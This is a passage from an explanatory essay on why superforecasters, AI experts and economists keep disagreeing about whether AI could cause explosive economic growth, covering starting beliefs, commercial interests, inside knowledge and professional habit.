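The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and given them reasons to understand each other's arguments. In its 2022 tournament, which also produced the benchmark forecasts, participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. Participants earned rewards for clear explanations and for correctly predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

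The participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they might not have given this one enough attention. The institute therefore ran a follow-up, called an adversarial collaboration, with 22 people who held opposing views on AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying the dispute, and had to summarise the other side's main arguments well enough to satisfy the people who held them. Their forecasts did not converge either.

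The result makes it unlikely that the two sides disagree simply because they haven't heard each other out. But 22 people are too few to show that nobody can change their mind about AI.

### Starting beliefs

Matt Clancy, the economist who wrote the Asterisk essay, argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in the magazine in 2023. He thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome what people already believed. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence about how the world works, and hardly any of that evidence is about AI.

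He gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces slow or explosive growth depending on the assumptions about AI. Someone who accepts the model's equations but finds the assumptions behind explosive growth implausible still has no reason to expect it.

Two reasonable people can remain far apart even after responding correctly to the same evidence. Suppose one gives explosive growth a 2.5% chance and the other gives it 25%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 5% and the second to 40%, which widens the gap between them from 22.5 percentage points to 35. To bring the first person up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't, and no one in this debate has evidence that strong.

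Starting beliefs do not fully explain the tournament's results, however. The superforecasters halved their forecasts, while the experts left theirs unchanged. If both groups had read the same arguments in the same way, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction. Perhaps the two groups interpreted the arguments differently, or perhaps the superforecasters responded mainly to how low other superforecasters' forecasts were.

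Participants also learned what the other side believed, which was itself evidence. A superforecaster who thought the AI experts had equally good judgement should have moved towards their estimate of 25% just on hearing it. Apparently few thought so. Each side may have had some reason to trust its own judgement more, since superforecasters have good records on other subjects and AI experts know more about AI.

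### Commercial interests

An obvious explanation for high forecasts is that the forecasters stand to gain financially from them. AI companies raise money from investors who expect large profits, and the companies' leaders predict that AI will have large effects. Erdil and Besiroglu's company exists to automate work, and the host who interviewed them disclosed that he had invested in it.

Self-interest may also motivate attacks on cautious economists. Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI* discusses a harsh article in *The Economist* about Daron Acemoglu, who gives one of the lowest growth estimates and wants governments to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. The blog post describes the criticism as part of a wider campaign by chief executives, investors and economics bloggers who want technology to advance without such steering. Such motives are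 hard to prove. People who own no shares in technology can also oppose steering it, and an economist who has published a low estimate has a reputation to protect.

The Chicago survey offers a rough test of whether financial interest is the main cause of high forecasts. If it were, people who work in AI should give higher forecasts than economists even in a survey, but the AI experts' median for growth in this decade was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. However, almost half of the AI experts worked in policy research, and employees who volunteer for an eight-hour survey may not think like their chief executives. They also have less to gain from a high forecast than an executive speaking to investors.

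A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but not to reject it. The company leaders' short-range predictions about AI capability were too optimistic, but Todd's comparison found them more accurate than those of many people with less at stake.

### Inside knowledge and professional habit

People at AI companies see new systems months before everyone else. Many academic economists have not tried hard to catch up. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* quotes a prominent academic who is shocked by how few colleagues have tried to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, thinks Acemoglu doesn't use the latest tools, and that readers should discount the views of anyone who doesn't.

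Mallaby nevertheless has a lot of sympathy with economists' view that firms will be slow to adopt AI, and he places mainstream economists between Acemoglu and Silicon Valley. It seems sensible to trust AI insiders more on capabilities and economists more on adoption. Someone who has tested an unreleased model knows more than an outsider about what AI will be able to do next year, but they learn very little from that test about how long a hospital will take to change its procedures, or whether people will want to spend more on what AI makes cheap.

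Inside knowledge also cannot explain much of the disagreement in the Chicago survey. Economists and AI experts gave similar probabilities to rapid progress, but they differed more about its effects in the late 2040s, which no one has inside knowledge of.

Economists' training may matter more. In spring 2020, two months into the covid-19 pandemic, nearly a third of new working papers from America's National Bureau of Economic Research dealt with it in some way. In 2024, after the emergency had ended, the bureau still published more papers on covid than on AI, according to the Hindustan Times. One reason the article gives is that the pandemic changed economic data almost overnight, while AI's effects have been hard to see. Economists who wait for good data will have less to say about AI, because its largest effects, if they come, are still ahead.

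They can build the same caution into their models. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu's estimate is small because it assumes AI will not do new things. An estimate based on how much cheaper today's tasks could become does leave out the value of, say, a drug that nobody has invented. In the Bennett School article, the economist Diane Coyle complains that almost all models, including optimistic ones, estimate how far AI can raise productivity, but few account for what people will want from the extra output.

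Technologists work in a field where extending a steep trend has often given the right answer, and they may expect the rest of the economy to behave the same way. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, calls young technologists too optimistic and accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision of a different sort".

Habits like these are hard to separate from starting beliefs, since many such beliefs come from a career spent on one kind of evidence. Economists know that American growth stayed near its long-run rate through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, so they reasonably doubt that AI will be different. It is just as reasonable for AI researchers, who have watched systems pass one supposed limit after another, to doubt that the next limit will hold.
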